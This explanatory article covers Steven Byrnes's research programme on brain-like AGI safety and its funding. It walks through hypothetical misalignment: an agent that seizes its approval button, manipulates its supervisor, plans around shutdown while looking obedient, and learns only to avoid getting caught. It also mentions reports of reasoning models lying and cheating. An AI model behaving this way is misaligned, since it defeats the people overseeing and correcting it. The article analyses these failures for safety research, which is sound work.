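# Uptake and Funding of Research on the Safety of Brain-Like AGI

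## What brain-like AGI is and why its safety is treated as a separate problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could learn and do the range of intellectual work that people do. One form it might take is brain-like AGI, software that learns and chooses by the same principles as the human brain, whether its programmers took those principles from neuroscience or reinvented them. The term does not cover a scanned copy of a particular person's brain, and it does not imply a humanlike character. Brain-like AGI safety is research on how to build and use such a system without it pursuing goals its makers never intended. The field is very small, and its main researcher is Steven Byrnes, who works for the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. The case for a separate, larger field depends a good deal on whether the results of other AI safety research would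 also hold for brain-like AGI. Most of that research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and Byrnes argues that many of its results will not hold for brain-like systems.

He first published the argument in 2022 as a series of fifteen posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He has revised it several times since, including a revision of the whole series that he announced on 23 January 2026 in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

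### Reward, value and prediction

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains software without showing it the right answers. The software, called the agent, acts and receives a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm makes whatever led to a high reward more likely next time. The reward function is the rule that computes the reward. For chess, a programmer might write a rule that returns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move in between. If the signs were swapped, the same algorithm would train the agent to lose.

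A reward that arrives only at the end of the game is little help in choosing the twelfth move. Agents therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward to expect from a given situation or plan. One standard method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate after each step by a fraction of its error. Leaving out refinements, the rule is:

new value = old value + α × (reward received + value of the next situation − old value)

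Here α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The agent also learns a world model, which predicts what follows from what. This lets it assess plans before trying them. It predicts where each plan leads and carries out the one whose outcome has the highest value. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero works roughly like this. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be more like MuZero than like a language model in the ways that matter for safety, though not exactly like either.

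Programmers write the reward function, which scores what has already happened. It is easy to confuse with the value function, which the agent learns through training and uses to score what it is considering.

### Two subsystems and the link between them

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether their parts have to learn their jobs. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. These parts start life able to learn but without knowledge, so their outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits for reflexes, drives, and the signals that train the learning parts by marking what is good or bad. Byrnes estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by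 volume, but he traces every human motive, including friendship and a sense of justice, to the Steering Subsystem.

The Steering Subsystem has its own, cruder sensory processing. In a mouse, visual signals go to the visual cortex and also to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, where an inborn circuit responds to a dark shape expanding overhead and makes the animal run. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have made this reflex depend on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns after birth and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a hawk.

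The concepts people reason with, such as debt or popularity, form in the Learning Subsystem, but the circuits that generate rewards have no access to what those concepts mean. Byrnes's model connects the two with learned predictors called "Thought Assessors".

When someone eats cake for the first time, sugar on the tongue triggers an inborn circuit in the brainstem, which sends out a reward signal and starts salivation. The Thought Assessors take as input whatever the cortex is representing at that moment, here the look and idea of cake, and use what the Steering Subsystem has just done as the correct answer. Each learns to predict its signal in advance. According to the sixth post, *Big picture of motivation*, the basic circuit predicts perhaps a fraction of a second ahead. In Byrnes's model, longer forecasts come from connecting such predictors in loops with the Steering Subsystem. A week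 later, the thought of walking to the bakery triggers a forecast of reward, and the Steering Subsystem's response to that forecast makes the thought attractive enough to act on. In reinforcement learning terms, the Assessor that forecasts reward is the value function, and the cortex supplies the world model.

Byrnes presents this hypothesis as something he believes, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. He thinks many of them have never considered the idea that most of the brain starts without knowledge. He says some researchers, such as the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, would probably accept it, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject it. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses the two-part picture and says it will probably matter for AI safety. As one piece of evidence, Byrnes notes that the telencephalon, which largely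 overlaps with the learning parts, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. These figures fit the idea that flexible intelligence needs a large learning system, but they do not show that the system starts without knowledge.

Brain-like AGI poses a safety problem because it could be intelligent without being decent. To work, it would need a few inborn drives, probably curiosity and some attraction to human language and activity, but not compassion or guilt. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who plan and reason well with social drives very unlike other people's. He bases this partly on people he has known, which is weak evidence for a general claim about the mind, but the claim only requires that a few such people exist. Programmers can leave out the social drives, which is easier than including them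 because nobody knows how to write them. They can also choose what to put in instead, and might well reward an agent for raising a company's bank balance.

### The approval button

An obvious remedy is to have a person supervise the agent. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes analyses the simplest version, in which the programmers connect the reward function to a physical button that a supervisor presses when she approves of the agent's work. He considers this a terrible plan but analyses it partly because he expects people to try it.

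The agent in the example already has a good world model, say from videos and a simulated environment, and its programmers have reset its value function to zero and switched off competing drives. The supervisor presses the button a few times while a video feed shows the agent her hand, because telling the agent about the button is not enough, just as nobody becomes addicted to a drug by reading about it. Each press gives a reward of 1. With a learning rate α of 0.5 and nothing of value afterwards, the value of "her hand is on the button" rises from 0 to 0.5 after the first press, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third.

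AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, needed millions of rewards to learn to play well. Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to need only a few, because it can use its world model to work out the rest. A person who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table and find the right bus without further reward along the way.

The supervisor then offers to press the button if the agent writes a working app. If she has kept her word before, the world model predicts that writing the app will lead to a press, the value function scores that plan highly, and the agent writes the app. So far the scheme works, and Byrnes thinks such a system could do an enormous amount of useful work. In his most ambitious example, the agent receives an account holding $100,000 and is promised a press once its owner has withdrawn $1 billion from that account, after a year's delay in which lawyers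 and accountants look for anything illegal.

As the agent learns more about people and machines, the range of plans it can consider grows. Its world model comes to include the facts that the supervisor can be manipulated and that the button is a switch on a wire. The agent can now predict what would happen if it took control of the button, and it scores that plan the same way it scores any other.

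In an invented example, an agent earns one press of the button a week through honest work but could get one every second by seizing the button. Over a year, that is 52 presses compared with roughly 31.5 million. If the agent rates plans by adding up expected presses, and a failed attempt would leave it with none for the year, seizing the button scores higher once the estimated chance of success passes about one in 600,000. People who might take the button back or switch the agent off then become obstacles to the plan.

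The reward function doesn't correct this, because it returns 1 for any press of the button, whether willing, coerced or by a robot. When an agent scores well on the rule as written but defeats its purpose, researchers call it specification gaming. Adding a penalty for seizing the button might not prevent this, because the value function scores the plan beforehand and the penalty arrives only after the agent controls the button. If the learned value function fails to anticipate the penalty, which is quite possible in a situation unlike anything in training, the agent goes ahead. Researchers call this second kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

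Reinforcement learning researchers see smaller failures of both kinds all the time, and respond by switching the agent off, editing the reward function and training again. Byrnes grants that this works today and will keep working for a while. He expects it to stop working once agents plan well enough to foresee being switched off and to plan around it, which may well include looking obedient.

Byrnes quotes one attempt to rescue the scheme, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which replaces the button with secret number sequences and gives the AI a bounded desire for them. The first sequence supplies 99 per cent of all the satisfaction the AI can ever get, the second 99 per cent of what remains, and so on, so stealing all the remaining sequences is worth hardly more than receiving the next one. If rebelling carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing that next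 sequence and cooperating carries less than 1 per cent, the AI cooperates. Bostrom recognised that an AI might doubt its operator's reliability too much for this to hold. Byrnes adds that programmers cannot simply choose the shape of a learned agent's desires, and he considers the number sequences only marginally better than a button on a wall.

It is much less clear what the agent would do after seizing control. It might force people to press the button, or build more buttons. A commenter on the post doubts that it would keep wanting presses, since human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replies that addicts have other drives competing with the drug, whereas the set-up removes such drives from the agent. He concedes that learned values are hard to predict in new situations.

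### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes describes two broad ways to do better in the twelfth post, *Two paths forward*. In the first, controlled AGI, the designers choose a goal for the system, such as "design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects" or "do whatever I ask", and build the system to pursue it.

The sentence is hard to turn into code. An agent easily learns to associate a button press with reward because the press is a visible event immediately before it, but helpfulness is not an event of that kind. The agent's world model may contain an entry that corresponds to helpfulness, but the learning algorithm created that entry along with millions of others, all unlabeled. There is also no example in nature of a mind controlled in this way, and Byrnes acknowledges that such control may be impossible.

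Byrnes would use interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained model represent, to help find the right entry, but warns against relying on it. Some entries may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of unspoken habits of a good salesperson. Checking the others by hand would take a very long time, and they keep changing as the agent learns. A company that keeps pausing its AGI for inspection may also lose to one that does not.

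The second path is social-instinct AGI. Researchers would work out which circuits in the human hypothalamus and brainstem produce compassion, guilt and respect for norms, edit them to leave out drives such as spite and the lust for power, and build the edited version into the AGI. Nobody would have specified the AGI's goals, and confidence in it would rest on knowing where those goals came from. This path does have a precedent in nature, because people with these social instincts sometimes behave well.

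It also rests on an unsolved scientific problem, since nobody yet fully knows how those circuits work. Solving that problem would not be enough, because an AGI will have no human childhood and perhaps many times more virtual neurons than a brain has room for. Its designers could not rely on observations of people alone to know what to expect, and would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce a conscience. A loving upbringing would not remove that need, because upbringing can only work on drives that are already there. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human families, sometimes with gruesome results.

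In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes tries to work out which drives an AGI should have. One candidate, Sympathy Reward, makes it rewarding to think that a friend is happy. If a very powerful agent had only this drive, it could end up strapping everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Another, Approval Reward, makes it rewarding to think that a friend thinks well of oneself, and in people it develops into pride, honesty and self-respect. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would restrain Sympathy Reward, but he worries that human honesty depends on some chance of getting caught, which a superintelligent system could eliminate. On the other hand, he notes that people care how they would look to Jesus or even a cartoon character, neither of whom is going to expose them. He leaves the argument unresolved. Another question is whose happiness would count, since a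 drive that extends too widely might lead the AGI to spend resources on teddy bears.

The twelfth post recommends work on both paths, which can share ideas and be combined. By 2026 Byrnes had become much more pessimistic about the controlled path than about the social one.

### Why work on language models may not carry over

A large language model gets its abilities differently. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of human writing. A model that can predict what a person would write next can also write it, so learning to predict teaches it how to behave with no further step. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that nothing in the brain works this way. For example, someone who sees a stranger queue for ice cream learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but whether she joins the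 queue depends on what she wants.

Developers adjust the model by reward only after this stage, which is called pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training shifts the language model towards answers that would score well, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model. Byrnes thinks pretraining accounts for about 99 per cent of why a language model produces a competent answer. He illustrates this with a difficult proof, using figures he admits are made up. The chance of a correct answer is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after RLHF, and 30 per cent after a later round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Counted in powers of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement in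 that example, so the 99 per cent figure is loose, but pretraining still contributes the most.

If he is right, chatbots behave mostly decently because they imitate human text, and a brain-like AGI that learned its behaviour from reward alone would not acquire decency that way. Good conduct in today's models would then be weak evidence about how such an AGI would behave.

Prosaic alignment is safety research that assumes AGI will come from methods like today's, in practice large language models. Byrnes wants people to do this research as preparation for one of several possible futures, but he doubts that some of its main methods would work on a brain-like system. For example, written principles and instructions favour some of the behaviours a model learned in pretraining over others, and a brain-like AGI would have no such set of pretrained behaviours to choose from.

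Another approach is to use predicted human ratings as the reward function. Language models are optimized only lightly against such ratings. When developers optimize harder, the model tends to find bizarre but harmless outputs that score well, such as one word repeated endlessly. A brain-like agent would need strong optimization to become capable at all. Ratings also cannot distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", and Byrnes expects a capable planner to end up with the latter.

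He is similarly doubtful about amplified oversight, in which weaker but trusted AIs check the work of stronger ones. Nobody knows how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy, so there would be no trusted AI to start with. The systems would also keep learning as they worked. After an AGI had spent six months building a company, its decisions would rest on everything it had learned in that time, and a checker could hardly judge one without redoing much of the work.

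All of this is theoretical, since nobody has built a brain-like AGI to test it on. Byrnes admits that it is hard to persuade people who use well-behaved language models every day.

The contrast has also become less sharp since 2022 because reinforcement learning plays a growing part in training language models. Developers now reward models for passing software tests or reaching correct answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which reinforces any behavior that earns the reward. Byrnes cites heavy users who report that the resulting "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than the previous generation. He blames some of this on faulty training environments, which developers can repair. He still thinks reward mostly selects among habits from pretraining, but he says this could change if the method grows enough, and that people should then worry more about language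 models scheming. In that case, choosing a reward function would become a pressing problem for language-model developers too, and research on it would be useful even if no one ever builds a brain-like AGI.

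## What the proponents asked researchers and funders for

Nearly every request on record comes from Byrnes. He ends his series with a list of open problems that he hopes others will work on. The May 2022 version had seven, and the January 2026 revision has eight. Of the eight, two look like ordinary neuroscience, three look like ordinary computer science, and three require talking openly about AGI. He sorts them this way because some readers have a boss or tenure committee that thinks AGI safety is stupid.

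Byrnes gives each problem up to five stars based on how enthusiastic he is about it. He doesn't list qualifications or say exactly when a problem would count as solved, so the last two columns of the table show what his descriptions imply.

| Problem | Stars in 2022 | Stars in 2026 | Skills | A finished result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the neuroscience in the series | 4 | 3 | Neuroscience, mainly reading and judging existing work | A careful assessment of whether the brain works as Byrnes describes |
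| Reverse-engineer human social instincts | 5 | 5 | Neuroscience, psychology and reinforcement learning theory | Readable pseudocode for the inborn circuits behind compassion, spite and the rest |
| Build a large open-source world model that people can read | 3 | 3 | Machine learning and knowledge engineering | A free web of labelled concepts to help people interpret an AGI's unlabelled ones |
| Build a secure, easy-to-use sandbox | 3 | 3 | Computer security and software engineering | A place where a new AGI can learn without escaping onto the internet |
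| Design reward functions | Not listed | 4, or 5 if aimed at alignment | Reinforcement learning | Many new kinds of reward function, ideally including one that makes an AGI care about people |
| Keep concepts sound in unfamiliar cases | 5 | 5 | Machine learning and philosophy | A method for refining a concept such as "helpful" in ways people endorse |
| Prove something about what a learned world model's entries mean | 5 | 5 | Mathematics | Theorems about what an AGI is trying to do |
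| Solve the whole problem | 5 | 5 | Some command of all the above | A complete plan, including training data and safety tests |

Byrnes's star ratings are a poor guide to where money would do the most good. He gives the sandbox three stars mostly because he knows little about the subject and doesn't want to champion it. He gives the proofs five, although he thinks they may be impossible. He gives the readable world model three because he sees perhaps a 50 per cent chance that future programmers would ignore even an excellent one, or gain little from it over a mediocre one.

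The rating for checking the neuroscience fell from four stars to three, which is odd given how much depends on it. Byrnes says that if his claims about the brain are nonsense, readers should discard the whole series. Some of the other problems would still be worth solving, since a secure sandbox and better reward functions would be useful for many kinds of AI. But nobody would look for social instincts in the way he proposes if his account of the brain were wrong.

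### Human social instincts

Byrnes expects the inborn circuits of the Steering Subsystem to be fairly simple. His example is a face detector in the superior colliculus, which seems to respond mostly to three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. He wants a similar account of the circuits behind friendship, spite and the sense of fairness, one that fits everyday behaviour and evolution as well as the anatomy.

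Byrnes thinks neuroscientists have neglected the question of what the brain's reward function is because their experiments don't depend on the answer. To study how a rat learns from reward, they need only one thing it likes and one thing it dislikes, such as cheese and electric shocks. His impression is that they have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and practically none directly about what its reward function is. He has not counted them, and he cites some work that comes close. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability. He complains that few people fit such findings into a theory of reward.

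The hard part, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem, is connecting a simple circuit to a complicated thought. Suppose a woman hears from Jun that Xiu finds her cute. She would react differently if Jun had named Fang instead, so some inborn circuit must respond to the difference. But her cortex learned who Xiu and Fang are, and it stores both as patterns among a vast number of unlabelled ones. The genome can arrange for one region of cortex to handle sound and another to handle vision, but that doesn't help here, because both pieces of news consist of the same kinds of data.

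At the end of 2022 he still had no answer. He suspected it involved brief moments in which one person's mind simulates another's feelings, but he could not name a single social instinct that worked this way. According to his yearly review, *My AGI safety research* (2024), he guessed late in 2023 that people have an inborn drive to feel liked or admired. He then had to work out how social status operates, and he followed a number of mostly unproductive leads before publishing *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch*. It gives a possible mechanism for that drive and for compassion and spite, which to his surprise were closely related in his model. The proposal includes a predictor that learns while a friend is physically present and later responds to the mere thought of her.

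Byrnes calls this great progress but admits that many details remain hazy. The sketch is still a hypothesis. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells, each with its own job, and nobody has measured most of them. Academic laboratories are slowly working through them, and Byrnes hopes that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, will speed this up within a few years. In 2022 he also suspected that the decisive experiments would be impossible in humans, which would matter a lot if human social instincts differ from those of rats. Even so, he would rather have several plausible theories than none.

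He gives two arguments for why any of this would help with AGI. The modest one imagines a future science that can predict what an AGI will grow up to want:

inborn drives + life experience → what the adult is trying to do

People are examples of this process, but scientists can't make much use of these examples without knowing what the first term contains. The bolder argument is for social-instinct AGI, in which programmers copy some of the drives directly.

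Commenters have asked Byrnes whether publishing such findings is wise. He thinks details of how the brain learns could help someone build AGI sooner, but expects details of its social drives to help little, since sociopaths are intelligent without them. If any of the findings did turn out to be dangerous in this way, he would probably withhold them. One commenter worried that a careless company might copy the drives badly and produce something worse than an indifferent AGI. Byrnes thinks publication would reduce that danger on balance, though he says reasonable people can disagree.

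### Reward function design

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes asks researchers to build a proper field for studying reward functions. He thinks the current study of them is too primitive to explain why human social instincts work as they do. Even a complete list of human drives would not tell a programmer how to write the reward function. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it.

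Byrnes likes a few ideas from the existing field. A curiosity drive rewards an agent for finding something new. Reward shaping adds small rewards along the way to a distant goal. Inverse reinforcement learning observes what someone does and infers what reward would explain it. He would like dozens more ideas like these. He would also value a proof that no reward function can make an AGI care about people.

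He complains that the people trying hardest to build such agents have barely considered the matter. He calls the proposals by the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Rich Sutton, by Yann LeCun, and by Jeff Hawkins cursory and flawed. He still gives them credit for having proposals, because most researchers in the area have none.

The companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), gives newcomers a set of starting concepts. The most useful is the distinction between "behaviorist" reward functions, which depend only on what an agent does or on the state of the world, and those that also depend on what the agent is thinking. Nearly all the reward functions in the technical literature are behaviorist. Byrnes thinks all behaviorist reward functions have the same weakness as human ratings, from which a capable agent learns only to avoid getting caught.

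He contrasts this with an imaginary offer from an all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, he presses a button that puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and prevents 100,000 people from contracting HIV. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in return for a bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out. Byrnes explains that human social drives respond to thoughts, so hurting the aliens feels bad to him even in secret. Similarly, someone who wears the baggy jeans her friends admire can feel proud when she is alone by imagining their approval.

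Rewarding a thought requires some mechanism, as Byrnes explains with an example about spiders. An inborn circuit can detect a big spider in view, but not one that the person only knows is under the bed. At first, the hidden spider seems bad because it resembles the visible one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its learned value starts at −0.8, the learning rate is 0.5, and nothing good or bad happens while it stays hidden. The update rule for the value function then moves the value to −0.4, −0.2, and −0.1. The person soon learns to feel better by closing her eyes, even though the spider is still there.

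In Byrnes's theory, the brain avoids this by placing a learned predictor before the reward signal as well as after it. The earlier predictor has learned what usually accompanies a visible spider, so it responds to the thought of a hidden one and triggers a real negative reward, which preserves the hidden spider's bad value. Byrnes thinks the same arrangement lets people care about a friend who is suffering in another city. An AI programmer could in principle build something similar, but would need to know which predictors to include and what to train them on.

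### Concepts in unfamiliar cases

Designers could also try to limit the damage from a bad reward function by no longer updating the agent's desires once it seems to want something decent. This is meant to prevent what Byrnes calls "over-sculpting", in which training fits an agent's desires so closely to the reward function that the agent exploits the function's faults, as the agent with the approval button does. But the agent would keep learning about the world, and would have to apply its old desires to situations that nobody had in mind when they trained it.

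The plan for controlled AGI would be to teach an agent what "helpful" means from labelled examples and then make it like the concept. People often learn concepts this way. They learn what a rock star is by noticing a few, and some of them end up wanting to be one. But a concept consists of many associations that usually go together, and in a strange enough case some apply and others don't. Byrnes asks whether it would be helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of belief in a false god. Doing so fits some of what people mean by helpfulness and conflicts badly with other parts, and he thinks the best answer is that it depends on what "helpful" means.

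A person can leave that question open, but a powerful agent will have to settle it in order to act, and its designers would want to influence how it does so. Researchers call this problem concept extrapolation. Byrnes gives it five stars but says he has no great ideas for solving it.

In 2022 Byrnes suggested an employer, Aligned AI, which Stuart Armstrong, who coined the term, had co-founded. Byrnes was cautiously optimistic about the company's work. By January 2026 he said it had done something vaguely in this area in the past, and he did not know whether it still did.

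### What Byrnes took up himself

Byrnes spent nearly all his working time on the series until May 2022. In the second half of that year he spent roughly 45 per cent of his time on social instincts, 45 per cent on other research and 10 per cent on outreach, and he planned to continue in the same way. He did not write a review for 2023, but the list of his writings in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* partly covers that year. In March 2023 he published a plan for what he called mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI, which involves giving an agent a liking for a chosen concept. In April he argued that connectomics would help to reduce the risk from AI.

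After making progress in 2024, he put the neuroscience on hold in 2025 and tried to use what he knew about drives to design a safe AGI. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he compares the year to wading through waist-deep mud. By the end of it he thought that both of his design aims, controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI, had severe problems that might have no solution. Controlled AGI still faces the problem of concept extrapolation. His biggest worry about social-instinct AGI is that human social instincts may only work well in a mind that runs at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power, and he doubts that anyone could keep an AGI in those conditions.

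His proudest achievement of 2025 is a better understanding of how a reward function could produce an agent that isn't ruthless, and most of the concepts in his starter pack date from that year. In 2026 he plans to solve the technical problem or prove that it has no solution, or at least get closer to doing so. A solution would include pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and a way to test parts of the design in advance. His next steps are to work out how an AGI with human-like social instincts would behave and to return to concept extrapolation. Two posts from 2025, on sympathy and approval as human drives, laid some of the groundwork for the first of these.

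Byrnes has worked on four of the eight problems: social instincts, reward functions, concept extrapolation and the attempt to put everything together. His reviews describe no project of his own on the sandbox or the readable world model. Other researchers want both for reasons unrelated to brain-like AGI, and he welcomes their interest. For the world model, he first suggested buying Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, but he now says machine learning might do the job better and cheaper. He considers work by several groups, including the Alignment Research Center, vaguely related to the proofs, but he has not found a research plan among them that he believes would lead all the way to a safe AGI.

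Nobody seems to have taken up the request to check the neuroscience. Byrnes wrote in both 2022 and 2026 that he knew of no careful analysis of his claims. He planned to turn some of his posts into a paper for a peer-reviewed neuroscience journal in the spring of 2025. In his review of that year, he reported a 200-page preprint of the series but did not mention a journal paper. He also published part of his neuroscience to-do list, in case someone else wanted to continue the work he had dropped.

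### The request to funders

Byrnes would like funders to issue requests for proposals, in which they name a topic and invite applications. He thinks at least some of the eight problems could, with work, be turned into such requests. In his view, applicants otherwise have to learn enough about AGI safety to show that their own idea is worth funding. With a good request, applicants would have less to learn, so a security engineer, for example, could apply to build the sandbox without first developing a theory of AGI. He invites anyone who could help write a request to email him.

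Byrnes made this appeal in 2022 and repeated it almost word for word in January 2026, changing seven programmes to eight. The closest public call is the *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies. The institute invites proposals for simulated modules based on brain functions such as empathy and social cognition, and for datasets that link connectomics with AI safety. A project on social instincts might well fit, but the call is much broader than Byrnes's list and also covers devices that enhance human abilities.

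Byrnes also strongly advises researchers against applying to ordinary science funders and trying to fit some safety work into the project. Such a project has to impress people with other goals, and he thinks the compromise sacrifices far more than applicants expect. He tried it early in his career, after others had warned him, and says he still dramatically underestimated how bad it would be. He ended up writing about AGI safety in the little time left over from a full-time job and two young children. He believes he did much more good in those spare hours than he would have by working all day on the best compromise project he could find. He gives the same warning about work tailored to a thesis committee or chosen mainly because it will look good on a CV.

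This is one person's experience, and he judges both sides of the comparison himself. The advice also fits some of his research problems better than others. A theorist can avoid ordinary funders fairly easily, but Byrnes says that academic groups are probably best placed to do the neuroscience experiments. Those groups depend largely on ordinary science grants, and some of what they learn about the hypothalamus will be useful to him however they described the work in their applications.

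In 2022, as far as Byrnes knew, all the money from people who share the goal came from philanthropic foundations. By 2026 he also listed occasional grants from governments and companies, and the safety teams of the large AI developers. He guesses that only a tiny share goes to technical research unrelated to language models. Yet he describes that subfield as small "but not saturated", and thinks that people with good ideas have a decent chance of finding funding and that funders have a decent chance of finding them.

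### Money or people

That "vice-versa" suggests that Byrnes sees a matching problem more than a shortage of money. He writes on the subject mostly for potential researchers. He tells them that they can reach the frontier much faster than in particle physics, that a neuroscience PhD is probably unnecessary for anything except the experiments, and that the pay will cover a mortgage and daycare. His podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, included about nine minutes on how people could help.

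In January 2026 he said he was happy to collaborate but not interested in hiring or supervising anyone, so a newcomer would have to find a salary and a supervisor elsewhere. He did not lack a salary himself, as the Astera Institute had supported him since August 2022. Brain-like AGI safety had no real meeting place of its own, and he wasn't sure it needed one, given how much it overlaps with other safety research.

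For some people, the immediate problem was money. In a comment on the closing post, one reader wrote that he and two others had begun simulating instinct-driven learning in a toy world, and asked how to apply for funding because larger neural networks would cost more to run. Laboratory experiments and wiring maps would cost far more. Concept extrapolation, by contrast, mainly needs an idea, and a grant can only pay for someone's time to look for one.

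No proponent appears to have published a budget for the programme or for any of the eight problems. Byrnes does not estimate how many researchers each problem would need or how long the work would take. A foundation that wanted to pay for the sandbox, for example, would first have to ask security engineers what it would cost.

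## Grant records: who paid and how grantmakers decided

In the January 2026 revision of his series, Byrnes put worldwide spending on AGI safety at about $150 million a year, using a tally that runs to 2024 and includes the AI companies' own safety teams. He thinks well under 1 per cent of that, or less than $1.5 million, goes to technical research unrelated to language models. The total depends heavily on what counts as safety research. Some people would include everything Anthropic spends, which Byrnes puts at $5 billion a year and rising, while others think the company is making matters worse. Brain-like AGI safety is only one part of the research unrelated to language models, and its clearest funding history is Byrnes's own.

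### From a hobby to a salary

Byrnes took up AGI safety as a hobby in 2019. By his account in *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* (2022), it was his fifth ambitious hobby. His job as a physicist in Boston alternated between lidar for self-driving cars and military navigation algorithms. He cared only about the lidar work and thought about it in the shower, so his safety research went faster when he was working on navigation.

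He soon started looking for a way to do the research for a living. The usual advice was to apply for an existing safety job or go back to graduate school, but he had high living expenses and didn't want to leave Boston. He also considered trying to get onto a project at work about uncertainty in machine learning, which was funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nothing came of these ideas, and he was later glad. He thinks blogging without pay let him move between subjects and teach himself neuroscience until he had made enough progress to get a grant.

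One reader, a software engineer, replied that he had tried this route and failed. He talked regularly with an alignment researcher and aimed only to write a short article extending one published paper, but his job left him too tired to write it. He had since saved some money and planned to quit and try again without funding. Funders who look for a record of good work will tend to miss people like him, especially in a field with hardly any paid posts where they could build one.

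When Byrnes announced that he would spend the next year working full-time on AGI safety, he said his own grant had arrived "out of the blue". He thanked Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and the donor lottery of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports people trying to do as much good as they can. He planned to study what algorithm the brain runs and apply the answer to AGI safety, and he offered to discuss his research proposal with anyone who emailed him. He did not say how large the grant was or why Barnes chose him.

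The dates come mostly from The Org's *Steven Byrnes*, a career profile in a business directory.

| Period | Source of money | Amount | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2021 | None; he had a job at Draper, an engineering laboratory | Nothing | Byrnes |
| March 2021, for a year | Beth Barnes, through the CEA donor lottery | Undisclosed | Barnes |
| The next five months, to August 2022 | Grant funding from an undisclosed source | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
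| Since August 2022 | Astera Institute | Undisclosed | Astera |

According to the profile, Byrnes lived on grants for about seventeen months, although he had announced a one-year grant. Barnes may have extended it, or Byrnes may have made the money last longer. In the introduction to his series, Byrnes thanks only Barnes and the lottery for financial support, so lottery money probably paid for most of the first version, which he finished in May 2022.

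### One winner and one decision

A donor lottery pools many people's donations and randomly picks one donor to decide where all the money goes. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) gives the example of someone who donates $5,000 to a $100,000 pot and gets a 5 per cent chance of directing all of it. On average, she still directs $5,000.

The lottery changes how much thought the decision justifies. Suppose choosing well takes 40 hours and twenty people have $5,000 each. If they all choose well, they spend a total of 800 hours allocating $100,000. In a lottery, only the winner has to do the work, and with $100,000 to give away, she can justify spending much longer than 40 hours. EA Funds' *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season* recommends lotteries to small donors for this reason.

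*Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (Sam Deere, 2019) describes two pots, one of $100,000 and one of $500,000. In February 2020 Deere named Elizabeth Barnes as the winner of the larger pot. A $5,000 ticket would have had a 1 per cent chance of winning that pot, but Deere did not publish how much Barnes had put in.

If donors contribute less than a lottery's full pot, a backstop funder makes up the difference and holds the remaining chances of winning. In 2019–20 this was Carl Shulman, using discretionary funds held at CEA. In the final lottery run by Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give more, 21 donors contributed about $108,600 of the $200,000 pot, which left the backstop funder with a 46 per cent chance of winning. When the backstop funder wins, the money can go towards later lotteries.

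Byrnes's grant almost certainly came from the pot that Barnes won, which would cap it at $500,000. It was probably much smaller, because Barnes was also supporting other researchers. One of them welcomed Byrnes to the "small family of people funded by Beth" and remarked on how different their research was.

Barnes had more freedom to choose than most grantmakers, but not complete freedom. Winners only recommend grants, while CEA legally holds the money and makes the grants. Deere warned that CEA was "likely to be somewhat averse to approving riskier grants". He offered to help winners in Britain and America set up a donor-advised fund instead, a charitable account from which the holder recommends donations.

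This arrangement favours unusual research in one respect, because a researcher has to convince only one person who has time to read. But that person has to know the researcher exists. Byrnes had been writing in public for about two years, on a site that many AI safety researchers read. If someone with other interests had won the larger pot, Byrnes might have stayed at Draper much longer.

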